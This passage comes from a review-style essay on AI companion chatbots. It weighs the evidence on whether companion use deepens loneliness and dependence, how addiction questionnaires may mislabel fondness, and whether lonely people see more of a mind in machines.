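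There is evidence that practicing with AI can help. In an experiment by Dunn and colleagues, described by the Association for Psychological Science, people thought of a hard conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with AI were more likely to have it than those who talked to AI about something unrelated. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026), which includes interviews with 18 people, found both social rehearsal and a risk of withdrawal.

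Neither study shows that companions help connected people practise social skills but replace human contact for isolated people. In the Character.AI survey, people with fewer confidants were only slightly more likely to use the app mainly for companionship, and this use was associated with lower well-being about equally in them and in better-connected people. If companions do widen the gap between the two groups, these figures suggest that the effect is small and arises mainly because isolated people are more likely to use them for company.

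### Whether unhappiness comes first

The main objection to the Character.AI survey is that it questioned people only once. Companionship use might lower well-being, or unhappy people might seek out companions and report lower well-being than non-users even if the companions helped. A divorce could also lead to both unhappiness and companionship use. Zhang and colleagues say their data can't establish cause. Diyi Yang, the senior researcher, went beyond what a one-time survey can show by saying in the Stanford article that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI".

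The loop starts with unhappy people using companions more, so showing that they do would not refute it. The critics need evidence that use then leaves people lonelier than they would otherwise have been. The one-year follow-up provides less of this evidence than its design suggests. Intensity of use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for people's initial well-being and later use. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people in person had lower well-being. But the researchers measured in-person time only in that survey, so they can't show that it had fallen. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not return for the second survey.

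Dunn and Dunnigan Folk surveyed about 2,000 adults four times over a year and found that emotional isolation predicted later increases in social chatbot use, and that social chatbot use predicted later increases in emotional isolation. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which two weeks without AI assistants slightly reduced loneliness and increased in-person contact, though most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks.

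Even if each step is real, the loop may be weak. Suppose that one standard deviation more loneliness raises companion use by $a$ standard deviations, and that one standard deviation more use raises loneliness by $b$. An initial rise in loneliness then grows, over many rounds, by a factor of

$$1 + ab + (ab)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - ab}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.2, the factor is about 1.04, so the loop adds about 4% to the original rise. If both are 0.7, the loop nearly doubles the rise. Loneliness would grow without limit only if $ab$ reached 1. An average across hundreds of users could be close to the lower figure while a few people, for whom both effects are strong, get much lonelier.

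## The view that dependence on AI companions is overstated

Some psychologists doubt that most bonds with AI companions are harmful, and think researchers too readily treat fondness or heavy use as a disorder. They can accept that a few people get into serious trouble. In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) note that new technologies have repeatedly set off moral panics, especially when people adopt them suddenly. By early 2025, researchers had published at least four questionnaires for "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorder. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of harm, distress, impaired control and impaired functioning, which studies of chatbots haven't provided.

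Wrongly calling someone's chatbot use an addiction can also do harm. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues worry about unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation. A lonely man who hears that his nightly chat is an addiction might give up something that helps him, or carry on and hide it.

### What would count as dependence

Suppose a widow talks to a companion app for an hour every evening. This shows only that she uses it often. Each stronger claim, such as that she is attached or addicted to it, needs its own evidence. The standards for attachment and addiction below follow a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*.

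| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Frequent use | Records of how often and how long she chats |
| Enjoyment | She finds the chats pleasant |
| Attachment | She likes to keep the app close, turns to it when upset, draws confidence from it to do other things, and minds being separated from it |
| Emotional dependence | She needs it for comfort and feels distress at losing it |
| Behavioural addiction | She has lost control of her use, for instance by trying to stop and failing, and it crowds out or damages other parts of her life |

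All of these descriptions except addiction could apply to a happily married person's relationship with their spouse, so distress at losing a companion can't establish addiction by itself. Long hours of use can't establish it either if the widow easily puts the app away when her sister comes to stay. Another possible sign of dependence is increasingly wanting something while enjoying it less, which researchers have begun to measure in users of relationship-seeking AI.

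Some evidence suggests that attachment can grow without dependence. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 89 people talked to a chatbot about topics such as stress and personal struggles for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks. They became more attached to it but did not report more dependence, and neither did 60 people who used AI as they normally would. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, word games were more habit-forming than Replika.

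### How questionnaires count fondness as a symptom

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Many of the studies adapted questionnaires about smartphones, computers or social media, and one took seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Most surveyed people only once, and 20 studied university or college students.

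One study's questionnaire included two items about loss of control, "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" and "I often use ChatGPT involuntarily". It also included "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend", "My life is filled with conversations with ChatGPT" and "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". Suppose a scale had only these five items, each scored from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Someone who loves ChatGPT and uses it constantly, but can stop at will, might score 1 on both control items and 5 on the others, for a total of 17. Someone who keeps using it against their will, but has no affection for it and prefers a search engine, might score 5 on both control items, 3 on the one about conversations and 1 on the other two, for a total of 15. The scale would therefore rank the first user as more dependent.

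A scale's name can also be misleading. Dagnino and colleagues classed six of the reviewed studies as being about psychological and emotional dependence, but only one used a questionnaire that mainly measured it, while four measured addiction-like behaviour instead. Five other studies in the review used a scale called Dependence on AI, which covers the fear of becoming obsolete and the need to maintain an up-to-date image. A high score on that scale may reflect worry about one's career more than any need for a chatbot.

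Research on social media has the same problem. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) points out that researchers add up all the items on the main questionnaires and use the total to decide who has a disorder and how common it is.

Some scales are better at distinguishing dependence from frequent use. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes one that covers failed attempts to cut back. Scores on the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale correlate with depression and distress, which Suh and colleagues take as evidence that it measures more than frequent use.

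But the follow-up by Suh and colleagues, which used an adapted version of that scale, shows how much the results depend on the choice of items. A year after the five-week experiment, they surveyed 114 of its participants. People's motives for using AI predicted problematic use, and what they used it for explained more of this link than how often they used it. Using AI to manage feelings or work through difficulties mattered most.

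The adapted scale left out irritability when unable to use AI and failed attempts to cut down, two of the clearest signs of addiction, because another questionnaire in the survey measured similar things. It added an item about becoming fully absorbed. The original scale also counts turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a symptom, so people who use AI to manage their feelings score higher partly by definition. Loneliness did not reliably predict problematic use, but a study of 114 people could easily miss a modest link.

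### The review of 12 studies

In their review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram of Marmara University, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and colleagues applied strict definitions of attachment and addiction to 12 studies from 2010 to 2025, ten of them peer-reviewed and two preprints. Dolan reports that the researchers separated studies of physical robots from studies of software, and scripted chatbots from generative ones. The 12 include Maples and colleagues' survey of students who used Replika, and a study that combined app reviews with written answers from 66 users.

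Impram and colleagues concluded that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the 12 studies demonstrate neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction. Impram told Dolan that researchers use "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" for very different experiences, so the team looked at what each study had measured. For instance, the Replika survey's figures on loneliness and support don't show whether students had tried to stop using the app or neglected other things for it.

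The review is better evidence about the state of the research than about users. In this narrative review, the researchers interpreted the studies without pooling their results and did not aim to cover every relevant one. They had also lost the detailed records of their original search. When they rebuilt the set, they dropped two sources and added a study they had overlooked, so another team might well have chosen a different set of twelve.

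The signs of attachment that De Freitas sees in companion users come from separate studies, so they don't show that any one person's bond serves all four functions of an attachment figure. The bond also seems to depend on the product. According to Harvard D3, people who used a general-purpose assistant, unlike Replika users, ranked it below their human relationships. Most people who seek company from AI use general-purpose assistants. *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (Petrova, 2025) reports on a study in which users' bonds rested more on habit and trust than on deep emotional connection.

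### Emotional use comes mostly from a few people

The best evidence on how many people use a chatbot emotionally comes from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search over 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. They looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, who had each ranked among a day's top 1,000 users by number of voice messages at least once.

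Even in this group, most people very rarely showed most of the cues, often in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth of users showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. In an earlier sample, most cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text, so a typical ChatGPT user probably shows even fewer. Among heavy users followed over time who had at least 14 days of use, emotional cues mostly stayed level or became less frequent, and only a minority showed a clear rise. If emotional use usually deepened with practice, more of these users should have shown a rise.

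The data are from late 2024, and people now use different models. Showing emotional cues is also different from being dependent, since someone can confide in ChatGPT every night and still manage well without it.

The 28-day ChatGPT trial, which Phang and colleagues also report, measured emotional dependence directly. Most participants used ChatGPT for little more than the required few minutes a day. Those who used it the most ended the trial more emotionally dependent on it, with more problematic use and less contact with other people. Participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have caused the dependence or resulted from it.

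OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of all weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. OpenAI tries to distinguish healthy engagement from exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Such attachment is closer to dependence than fondness is.

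When attachment is this rare, small detection errors can greatly distort estimates of how common it is. If 500 in every million users were attached in this way, a detector that caught 90% of them but also wrongly flagged one in every thousand other users would flag 450 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. The reported share would be 0.145%, about three times the true share of 0.05%. The detector could also underestimate the share by missing people who depend on ChatGPT but never show it in what they write.

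### Satisfied and struggling users

Averages can hide different results among people who use companions in similar ways. In *Chatbot Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024) surveyed 404 people who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more, and sorted them into seven types by their psychology and habits.

| Type | Share | Use | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate | 23% | Average | Low |
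| Fulfilled dependent | 18% | High | Below average |
| Lonely light | 15% | Average | High |
| Lonely moderate | 14% | Average | High |
| AI-wary light | 12% | Average to low | Low |
| Socially challenged frequent | 11% | Average, in short sessions | High |
| Disengaged light | 8% | Minimal | Average |

The "fulfilled dependent" and "lonely moderate" users had the highest scores for problematic use, with no significant difference between them. Yet the fulfilled users had adequate social lives and said that the chatbot had improved their dealings with people, while the lonely ones had little social contact and preferred chatbots to people. A sceptic would see this as a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of harm. But the fulfilled users may have a problem they haven't noticed, or one that hasn't harmed them yet.

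The types overlap. Liu and colleagues measured how well people fit their own type compared with the next closest type, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the average was −0.04. Many participants could just as well have been placed in a neighbouring type.

A newer study found that people with the strongest bonds with AI were the least lonely. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five profiles. The 6.5% with the closest bonds, about 30 people, averaged 2.6 for loneliness on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who treated the AI most like a tool. The profiles accounted for only 4% of the variation in loneliness, but 34% of the variation in how close and cared for the AI made people feel.

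This counts against the idea that a close bond with an AI usually goes with misery, but it doesn't show that the bonds are harmless. The survey questioned current users once, so it left out anyone who had bonded with a companion, suffered for it and quit. One of its loneliness questions asked how often people lacked companionship, and someone devoted to an AI partner may answer "rarely" because they count the AI. The profiles also included no measure of distress at losing a companion or of failed attempts to stop using one.

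### Rare problems among very many users

Critics can accept that dependence is rare and still think it matters. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, and that the same share have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) converts the suicide figure into a number of people, and the attachment figure likewise comes to more than a million a week. Even if two thirds of the attachment cases were false alarms, over 300,000 would remain. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) draws a comparison with drugs, which many people use without becoming addicted but which destroy the lives of others.

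Some users do describe the kind of dependence that sceptics want evidence of. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, studied users' own accounts and found people hooked on role-play, on a chatbot friend or partner, or on endless questions and answers. According to Neuroscience News, the accounts include damage to work and relationships and failed attempts to quit. These accounts are good evidence that such cases exist, but not of how common the cases are, because people who have no trouble stopping rarely write about it.

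Replika's removal of erotic role-play was a natural test of whether users become distressed when they lose something they value in a companion. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes a study of a Reddit community in which users reacted with grief and anger, and compares this to withdrawal. A sceptic can reply that people also grieve for a friend, and nobody calls that withdrawal. This answers the claim that users are addicted, but not the claim that they are emotionally dependent, since people can be emotionally dependent without losing control. Shen and colleagues warn that a problem can harm people even if it has no diagnosis.

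The lack of proof in 12 studies is also weak evidence that addiction is rare. If researchers assessed 100 randomly chosen users and found that none were addicted, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Researchers can't establish even that upper limit from a study that didn't measure loss of control.

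## Does loneliness make people see minds in machines?

The argument that loneliness leads to dependence on AI companions starts with the claim that lonely people more readily see a humanlike mind in a chatbot. Most tests of this claim have used alarm clocks, pets, dolls' faces or robots rather than chatbots. The early studies supported it, but the largest study since then found little or no link between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism. In experiments in China, people saw robots as more humanlike after thinking about times they felt close to others. Making people feel lonely may still have an effect, but few experiments have tested this with machines.

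### Gadgets, gods and pets

Nicholas Epley, whose three-factor theory predicts the link, published the first well-known evidence for it with three colleagues in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008). In Study 1, people answered questions about chronic loneliness and rated descriptions of technological gadgets. Two of the gadgets, which a later team reused, were Clocky and Pillow Mate. Gizmodo describes Clocky as an alarm clock on wheels that rolls away when it goes off, and Pillow Mate as a body-shaped pillow that its owner can program to hug. Participants rated, for example, whether Clocky had a mind of its own or free will. Lonelier people gave the gadgets higher ratings on such qualities.

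Study 1 had 20 participants, according to a review in Chambers (2022), *Are loneliness and free will beliefs associated with anthropomorphism?* With so few people, a correlation must be at least 0.44 to be statistically significant, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. If the true correlation were 0.1, a study of this size could detect it only by overestimating it more than fourfold. The result justified running a larger study, but it is not a reliable estimate of how strong the link is.

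The other two studies made people feel lonely for a short time. In Study 2, the researchers gave participants a false forecast of their future, either lonely or full of lasting relationships. Those told they would be lonely reported stronger belief in supernatural beings such as God and angels. In Study 3, participants watched a film clip that made them feel lonely, frightened or neither, and then described a pet. The lonely group was more likely to choose traits such as "thoughtful" and "sympathetic". Fear didn't have the same effect, which suggests that the effect comes from loneliness rather than from unpleasant feelings in general.

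Only Study 1 concerned machines, and it measured loneliness without changing it, so no experiment in the 2008 paper shows that loneliness caused anyone to see a mind in a machine. Epley told the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, that in each experiment lonely people were more likely to see humanlike traits in nonhuman agents "or to believe in commonly humanized religious agents such as God". These outcomes differ. Someone who has just heard that they will end up alone might turn to God for comfort, or because a church offers company, without becoming more inclined to think that an alarm clock has intentions. A dog also has feelings of some kind, so a lonely owner who calls it sympathetic may just be paying it more attention.

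In an early experiment, *Loneliness makes the heart grow fonder (of robots)*, Eyssel and Reich (2013) induced loneliness in some participants, then asked all of them to judge FloBi, a robot head with a humanlike face. The lonely participants saw FloBi as more humanlike than the others did. This is closer to the claim about chatbots than anything in the 2008 paper, but it is a single experiment in a two-page conference paper.

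### When a face looks alive

Powers, Worsham and colleagues (2014), in *Social Connection Modulates Perceptions of Animacy*, studied a more basic judgement, whether a face is alive. They blended human faces with the faces of dolls and statues to make series of images that ran from 0% to 100% human. Students sorted the images into animate and inanimate, and the researchers fitted a curve to each student's answers:

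$$P(c) = \gamma + (1 - \gamma - \lambda)\left(1 - e^{-(c/\alpha)^{\beta}}\right)$$

Here $c$ is how human the face looks, and $P(c)$ is the chance that the student calls it animate. The curve's steepness is $\beta$, while $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ allow for students who sometimes misjudge even an obvious doll or an obvious human. The most important number is the threshold, $\alpha$. If $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are zero, a student calls a face animate 63% of the time when $c$ equals $\alpha$. A student with a lower threshold calls less human-looking faces animate.

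In the first study, 29 students had an average threshold of 68.9% human. They also completed the Need to Belong Scale, which measures how much people want social connection with statements such as "I want other people to accept me". Students who wanted it more tended to have lower thresholds (r = −0.37), but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.65 to −0.01, so the true correlation could be strong or close to zero. The scale also doesn't measure loneliness, since a popular student who badly wants to be liked would score high on it.

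In the second study, an experiment, students took a personality test and received made-up results that predicted either a lonely, isolated life or one full of stable relationships. They then sorted faces into "alive" and "not alive". The average threshold was 66.1% human in the lonely group and 73.2% in the other, a large difference (d = 0.83). If a face is 70% human and the curve has a steepness of 10, a student with the lonely group's average threshold would call the face alive about 83% of the time, while a student with the other group's would do so about 47% of the time.

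The final analysis included only 42 students, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.5 standard deviations. The lonely forecast also put people in a worse mood. Powers and colleagues describe that difference as not large, but their figures imply a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, which is big enough to matter. They say that earlier experiments with the same method mostly found no change in mood, and that when mood did change, it did not explain the results.

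A bigger difficulty is that the experiment had no neutral group, since everyone heard either that they would be lonely or that they would be loved. The lonely forecast may have made students more willing to see life in a face, or the happy forecast may have made them less willing. Perhaps both happened, because the average threshold in the first study, where nobody received a forecast, fell between those of the two groups. But this comparison is rough, because the first study used different students and labels.

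Seeing life in a face is also different from thinking that a machine has feelings. People judge a face in a moment, largely by how it looks, while someone who uses a text chatbot for a month has plenty of time to think about what it is.

### Thinking of someone close

In 2016, Jennifer Bartz and colleagues used the gadgets again in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*. They recruited 178 people online, about nine times as many as in the original gadget study, and again found that lonelier people saw the gadgets as more humanlike. They also ran an experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to "Reconnect" Through Anthropomorphism*, in which some participants first thought about someone they were close to and others about an acquaintance. Those who had thought about someone close saw the gadgets as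 less humanlike.

This supports the theory well, because the experiment concerned machines and changed people's sense of connection. But it tested whether connection lowers anthropomorphism, while the claim about lonely users is that a lack of connection raises it. The first could be true without the second. A reminder of a loving sister might satisfy a wish for company that most people have to some degree, even if a lonely week does little to increase that wish.

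Bartz and colleagues also found that attachment anxiety, a tendency to worry that other people don't love you enough and might leave, predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did. *An examination of dispositional social needs, agent knowledge*, a study of how people humanise products, cites work by Kwok and colleagues that also linked attachment anxiety to anthropomorphism.

Attachment anxiety would plausibly matter more than loneliness because an anxiously attached person wants closeness and looks for signs of it. A lonely person may do the same, or may have decided that people aren't worth the trouble. Two users who live alone and score equally high on a loneliness scale could therefore read the message "I missed you today" differently. The one who worries about being unloved might search it for evidence of real feeling, while the other might barely notice it.

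Still, anxiously attached people are often lonely, and 178 participants are too few to separate two overlapping traits with much confidence. If anthropomorphism truly correlated at 0.3 with attachment anxiety and at 0.2 with loneliness, and the two traits correlated at 0.5 with each other, a study of this size would detect the difference between the first two correlations only about a quarter of the time. It could also find the stronger correlation for loneliness.

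### The Registered Report

The strongest evidence against the link is a Registered Report. Reviewers approve the plan for such a study before the researchers collect any data, so the researchers can't change their hypotheses to fit the results and the reviewers can't reject the paper because the results are disappointing. In *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 885 of the Americans they recruited online. They asked about chronic loneliness and the original gadgets, and added questions about pets and supernatural beings, the subjects of the other two 2008 studies.

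A study of 885 people found weak or no support for a link between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism. A sample that size has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.09, so if lonely people had been much more inclined to see minds in gadgets, the study would almost certainly have shown it. Chambers (2024), the editor who recommended the paper, calls the result a non-replication in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*.

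The study's main weakness is its measures, most of which came from the original study. The researchers acknowledge two problems in Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750*. Many answers were at or near the bottom of the scale, because few people think that an alarm clock is conscious. The different measures of anthropomorphism also correlated only weakly, so they may not measure a single tendency. For example, a person who talks to her dog as if it understood her may reject the idea that a pillow has intentions.

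Both problems can hide a real link. If nearly everyone answers "not at all", lonely people's answers can't differ much from other people's. The large sample made up for some of this. If poor measurement had halved a true correlation of 0.2, the study would still have had about an 85% chance of detecting the remaining 0.1. Poor measurement could therefore have hidden a small link, or one that appears only when a thing is humanlike enough for people to disagree about whether it has a mind. It is unlikely to have hidden a strong link between loneliness and seeing minds in gadgets.

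It is also unclear whether people in the 2008 study rated the gadgets any higher. When a reviewer, John Protzko, asked, the researchers replied that Epley's team had never reported average ratings. If those ratings were equally low, the original result rested on small differences among 20 people who mostly thought gadgets have no minds.

One finding does support another part of Epley's theory, that people see things as humanlike partly because they need to understand and predict them. People who felt a gadget was easy to control saw it as less humanlike. If the same holds for chatbots, a companion that sometimes surprises its user might seem more like a person than one that always obeys, whether or not the user is lonely.

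### Whether the gadgets were too old

Defenders of the link can object that Xiao and colleagues used gadgets from 2008. Clocky, an alarm clock that runs away, may have seemed almost alive then. The team collected its data between December 2022, when reviewers approved the plan, and March 2024, when it submitted the results. ChatGPT had come out days before the approval, and people who had talked to software that answers in full sentences may have found Clocky less impressive.

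Protzko anticipated this objection and called it a trap. When a replication finds nothing, critics can say that the materials were out of date if the team kept the old ones, or that it didn't really repeat the study if it used new ones. Xiao and colleagues accept that the old gadgets might have contributed to their result, but they point out that people usually raise such objections after seeing the results. They would prefer to compare many studies to see whether the age of the materials matters.

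The same study also found little or no link between chronic loneliness and how people saw pets and supernatural beings, which counts against the objection because neither has become dated since 2008. The gadgets were already eight years old when Bartz and colleagues published their positive result, so age could explain the difference only if the link lasted until then and largely disappeared over the next seven or so years. That is possible, given how much technology changed in that time, but the larger sample and the plan approved in advance are simpler explanations.

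Studies of mobile phones do find a link between loneliness and anthropomorphism. *College students' loneliness and mobile phone addiction* (2025) reports that lonelier students were more likely to treat their phones as humanlike, and *The relationship between loneliness and mobile phone addiction among Chinese college students* (2023) also connects the two. Both are surveys, so they can't show that loneliness came first. Phones are also a special case because people use them to reach their friends. A lonely student who feels that their phone keeps them company may be thinking of the people and videos on the screen.

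A survey about anthropomorphism in general suggests how large the link might be. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* tested whether loneliness explains why adults with more autistic traits tend to anthropomorphise more. Adults' loneliness correlated at only 0.08 with their total score on an anthropomorphism questionnaire covering childhood and the present, and at 0.22 with their score on the part about the present.

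Even the higher correlation, 0.22, is modest. At that level, about 59% of people who are one standard deviation lonelier than average would anthropomorphise more than the typical person does, compared with about 53% at a correlation of 0.08. Loneliness would therefore be a very weak predictor of whether a particular user thinks a chatbot has feelings.

The older view, that a lack of social connection makes people anthropomorphise more, remains common in the literature. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a 2026 review of research on robots, says that empirical studies have supported it and cites the work of Epley and Bartz. The view is reasonable based on those studies alone.

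### When connection makes robots seem more human

In *Social Connectedness Promotes Robot Anthropomorphism* (2024), Jianning Dang and Li Liu suggest that people see minds in things partly to explore the social world, and doubt that they do so mainly to make up for missing company. People who feel secure with others find relationships rewarding and may be curious about new ones, including with a robot. On this account, lonely people should be less inclined than others to see a robot as humanlike, or at least no more inclined.

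*Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* (Hedrih, 2023) describes three experiments with 599 Chinese adults in total. In the first, 299 people each thought about a time when they felt connected to others, a time when they felt disconnected, or something neutral. They then watched a short video of a man knocking over a robot and rated how much the robot could think, feel pain or have free will. The connected group gave it the highest ratings, even after the researchers adjusted for good mood. The disconnected group rated it about the same as the neutral group.

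Unlike Powers and colleagues, Dang and Liu had a neutral group, so they could tell which memory changed the ratings. With about 100 people in each group, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. If disconnection affected judgements of robots as strongly as the lonely forecast seemed to affect judgements of faces (d = 0.83), they would almost certainly have detected it. They could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

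The video may have influenced the result, because people who have just remembered being close to someone might feel more sympathy for a victim, and a person who pities a robot is likely to say that it feels pain. The second experiment avoided this problem by showing 200 people pictures and descriptions of two robots, a receptionist called Xiaody and a companion called Lovot, designed to provide comfort and feelings of love. Those who had thought about connection were more interested in interacting with robots, and people who were more interested saw the robots as more humanlike.

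In the third experiment, the researchers changed people's interest in robots directly. Participants agreed or disagreed with statements about interacting with robots, then received false feedback that their interest was high or low. Those told it was high saw both robots as more humanlike, though some may have felt they ought to rate the robots generously to be consistent with the feedback. None of the participants in the three experiments met a real robot.

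Dang and Liu's results seem to contradict those of Bartz and colleagues. Both teams had people think about being close to someone, but the effects went in opposite directions. This may be because the two teams had people judge different things. People can't make friends with Clocky, so someone who feels loved has little reason to humanise it. A robot designed for affection is a possible companion, and someone who feels at ease with others might be curious about it. Bartz's comparison group also thought about an acquaintance, while Dang and Liu's didn't think about connection at all, and the two teams studied different populations. No experiment has yet separated these explanations by giving the same people both a gadget and a companion robot to judge.

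If the first explanation is right, chatbots are more like Lovot than Clocky. A curious, sociable person who tries a companion app might then see as much of a mind in it as a lonely person does, but for a different reason.

Other studies of robots are also inconsistent. *Social Robots As Companions for Lonely Hearts* (2023) found that chronic loneliness had no overall effect on how much 137 people thought a robot could feel or plan, though it had different effects depending on what the robot looked like. *Germ-Free Robotic Friends* (2022) found that people who felt lonelier during the COVID-19 pandemic thought a robot was more capable of planning and acting, and were more willing to confide in it. The pandemic made many people lonely who normally weren't, so this study comes closer than most surveys to measuring passing loneliness in ordinary life. But the pandemic also made a robot more attractive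 because it couldn't infect anyone.

### Chronic and induced loneliness

The Registered Report tested only chronic loneliness. It covered pets and supernatural beings but did not repeat the experiments in which Epley's team used a false forecast or film clips to make people feel lonely, so it doesn't overturn those results. The table separates the evidence on chronic loneliness from the evidence on induced loneliness.

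| Study | People | Loneliness or connection | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction*, Study 1 | 20 | Chronic loneliness | Gadgets | Higher ratings from lonelier people |
| *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* | 178 | Chronic loneliness | Gadgets | Higher ratings from lonelier people |
| *Social Robots As Companions for Lonely Hearts* | 137 | Chronic loneliness | Robots | No overall effect |
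| Xiao and colleagues | 885 | Chronic loneliness | Gadgets, pets, supernatural beings | Weak or no link |
| Powers and colleagues, Study 2 | 42 | Forecast of a lonely or a connected life | Faces | Lower threshold for "alive" in the lonely group |
| *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* | 178 | Thoughts of someone close or of an acquaintance | Gadgets | Lower ratings after thoughts of someone close |
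| *Social Connectedness Promotes Robot Anthropomorphism*, Study 1 | 299 | Memory of connection or disconnection, or neither | A robot | Higher ratings after memories of connection, no change after disconnection |

The largest study should count the most for chronic loneliness, because it had more than twice as many people as the other three in this table combined and the researchers set their plan in advance. The evidence doesn't support a strong link, but a small one remains possible for gadgets, and a somewhat larger one for things that look or sound more human.

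Evidence on induced loneliness is thinner and harder to interpret. Chambers notes that later studies produced mixed results, particularly on whether the experimental methods work. The methods also differ. Some studies give participants a false forecast that they will be lonely in the future. Others ask them to remember feeling left out, which may remind them that they got over it, or show them a film clip, which may make them feel sorry for a character. None of these is much like coming home to an empty flat, and a participant who reacts to one may not react to another.

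The distinction matters for companion users because a survey of chronic loneliness would almost entirely miss a passing effect. A nurse with good friends and a low score on the UCLA loneliness scale might regard her chatbot as a clever program on most evenings, but find its sympathy sincere on a night when her friends cancel dinner and she feels left out. If many people reacted this way, passing loneliness would affect how they see chatbots even though chronically lonely users saw no more of a mind in them than others did on average. To test this, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly, on good evenings and bad ones. The experiments described here each compared groups of people after a single session.

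### Loneliness or the desire to connect

Perhaps the results conflict because the desire to connect makes people see minds in things, while loneliness itself doesn't. Chronic loneliness can wear that desire down, which would explain why Xiao and colleagues found so little. The students in Powers's first study who most wanted connection needed the least evidence to see a face as animate. Attachment anxiety, which involves a strong desire for closeness, predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people with a stronger desire to connect saw Replika as more humanlike.

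The proposal that the desire to connect makes people see minds in machines leads to a different prediction from the theory that loneliness does. Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, rate how much connection they want and how much they have, from 0 to 10. Ana wants 9 and has 8, a gap of 1. Ben wants 4 and has 1, a gap of 3, so he is lonelier. If loneliness matters, Ben should see more of a mind in a chatbot. If the desire to connect matters, Ana should, even though she already has most of the connection she wants.

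Epley's theory concerns an unmet need, so it might predict the strongest effect in people who want much more social connection than they have. To test that, researchers would have to measure both how much connection people want and how much they have. Powers and colleagues measured only how much people want, and Xiao and colleagues measured loneliness, which reflects the gap between the two. Neither study can show whether an unmet desire for connection has more effect than one that friends already satisfy.

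Researchers have also measured the desire to connect in ways that aren't interchangeable. The Need to Belong Scale measures a lasting trait, while Guingrich and Graziano asked whether people wanted someone to talk to at that moment. Someone may generally care a lot about being accepted and still want to be left alone tonight, so results from the two scales could agree by coincidence.

Two findings don't fit the proposal well. Bartz and colleagues found a link with loneliness itself, though attachment anxiety might account for some of it. The disconnected group in Dang and Liu's first experiment is harder to explain. If remembering a time of disconnection makes people want company, and wanting company makes them see minds, that group should have rated the robot higher than the neutral group did. Perhaps the memory didn't make them want company, or made them want human company in particular,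 but the researchers would have had to ask them to find out.

Dang and Liu's later experiments suggest a narrower hypothesis that fits the evidence better. People who became interested in interacting with robots saw them as more humanlike, so the effect may depend on wanting a relationship with a particular machine rather than on wanting connection in general. A lonely man who wants his old friends back may have no interest in a chatbot, while a sociable teenager who finds chatbots fascinating may want to get to know one.

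This version also suggests how loneliness could matter in practice without changing how people perceive machines. Loneliness may make some people more likely to download a companion app. But most people who have chosen to talk to a chatbot are interested in it, so among users, loneliness may only weakly predict how much of a mind they see in it.

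## Does seeing a mind in a companion change its effects?

Someone who thinks a chatbot has feelings may take more comfort from its sympathy, and feel less need to call a friend, than someone who thinks it only produces text. In the best trial of a companion app, people who saw more of a mind in the chatbot thought it had affected their social lives more, mostly for the better, but the trial can't show that seeing a mind caused this. Other experiments that changed how people thought about a machine and then measured the effects come closer to showing cause, but most of them used household products or short written replies, not companions that people talk to for weeks.

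### Three weeks of Replika or word games

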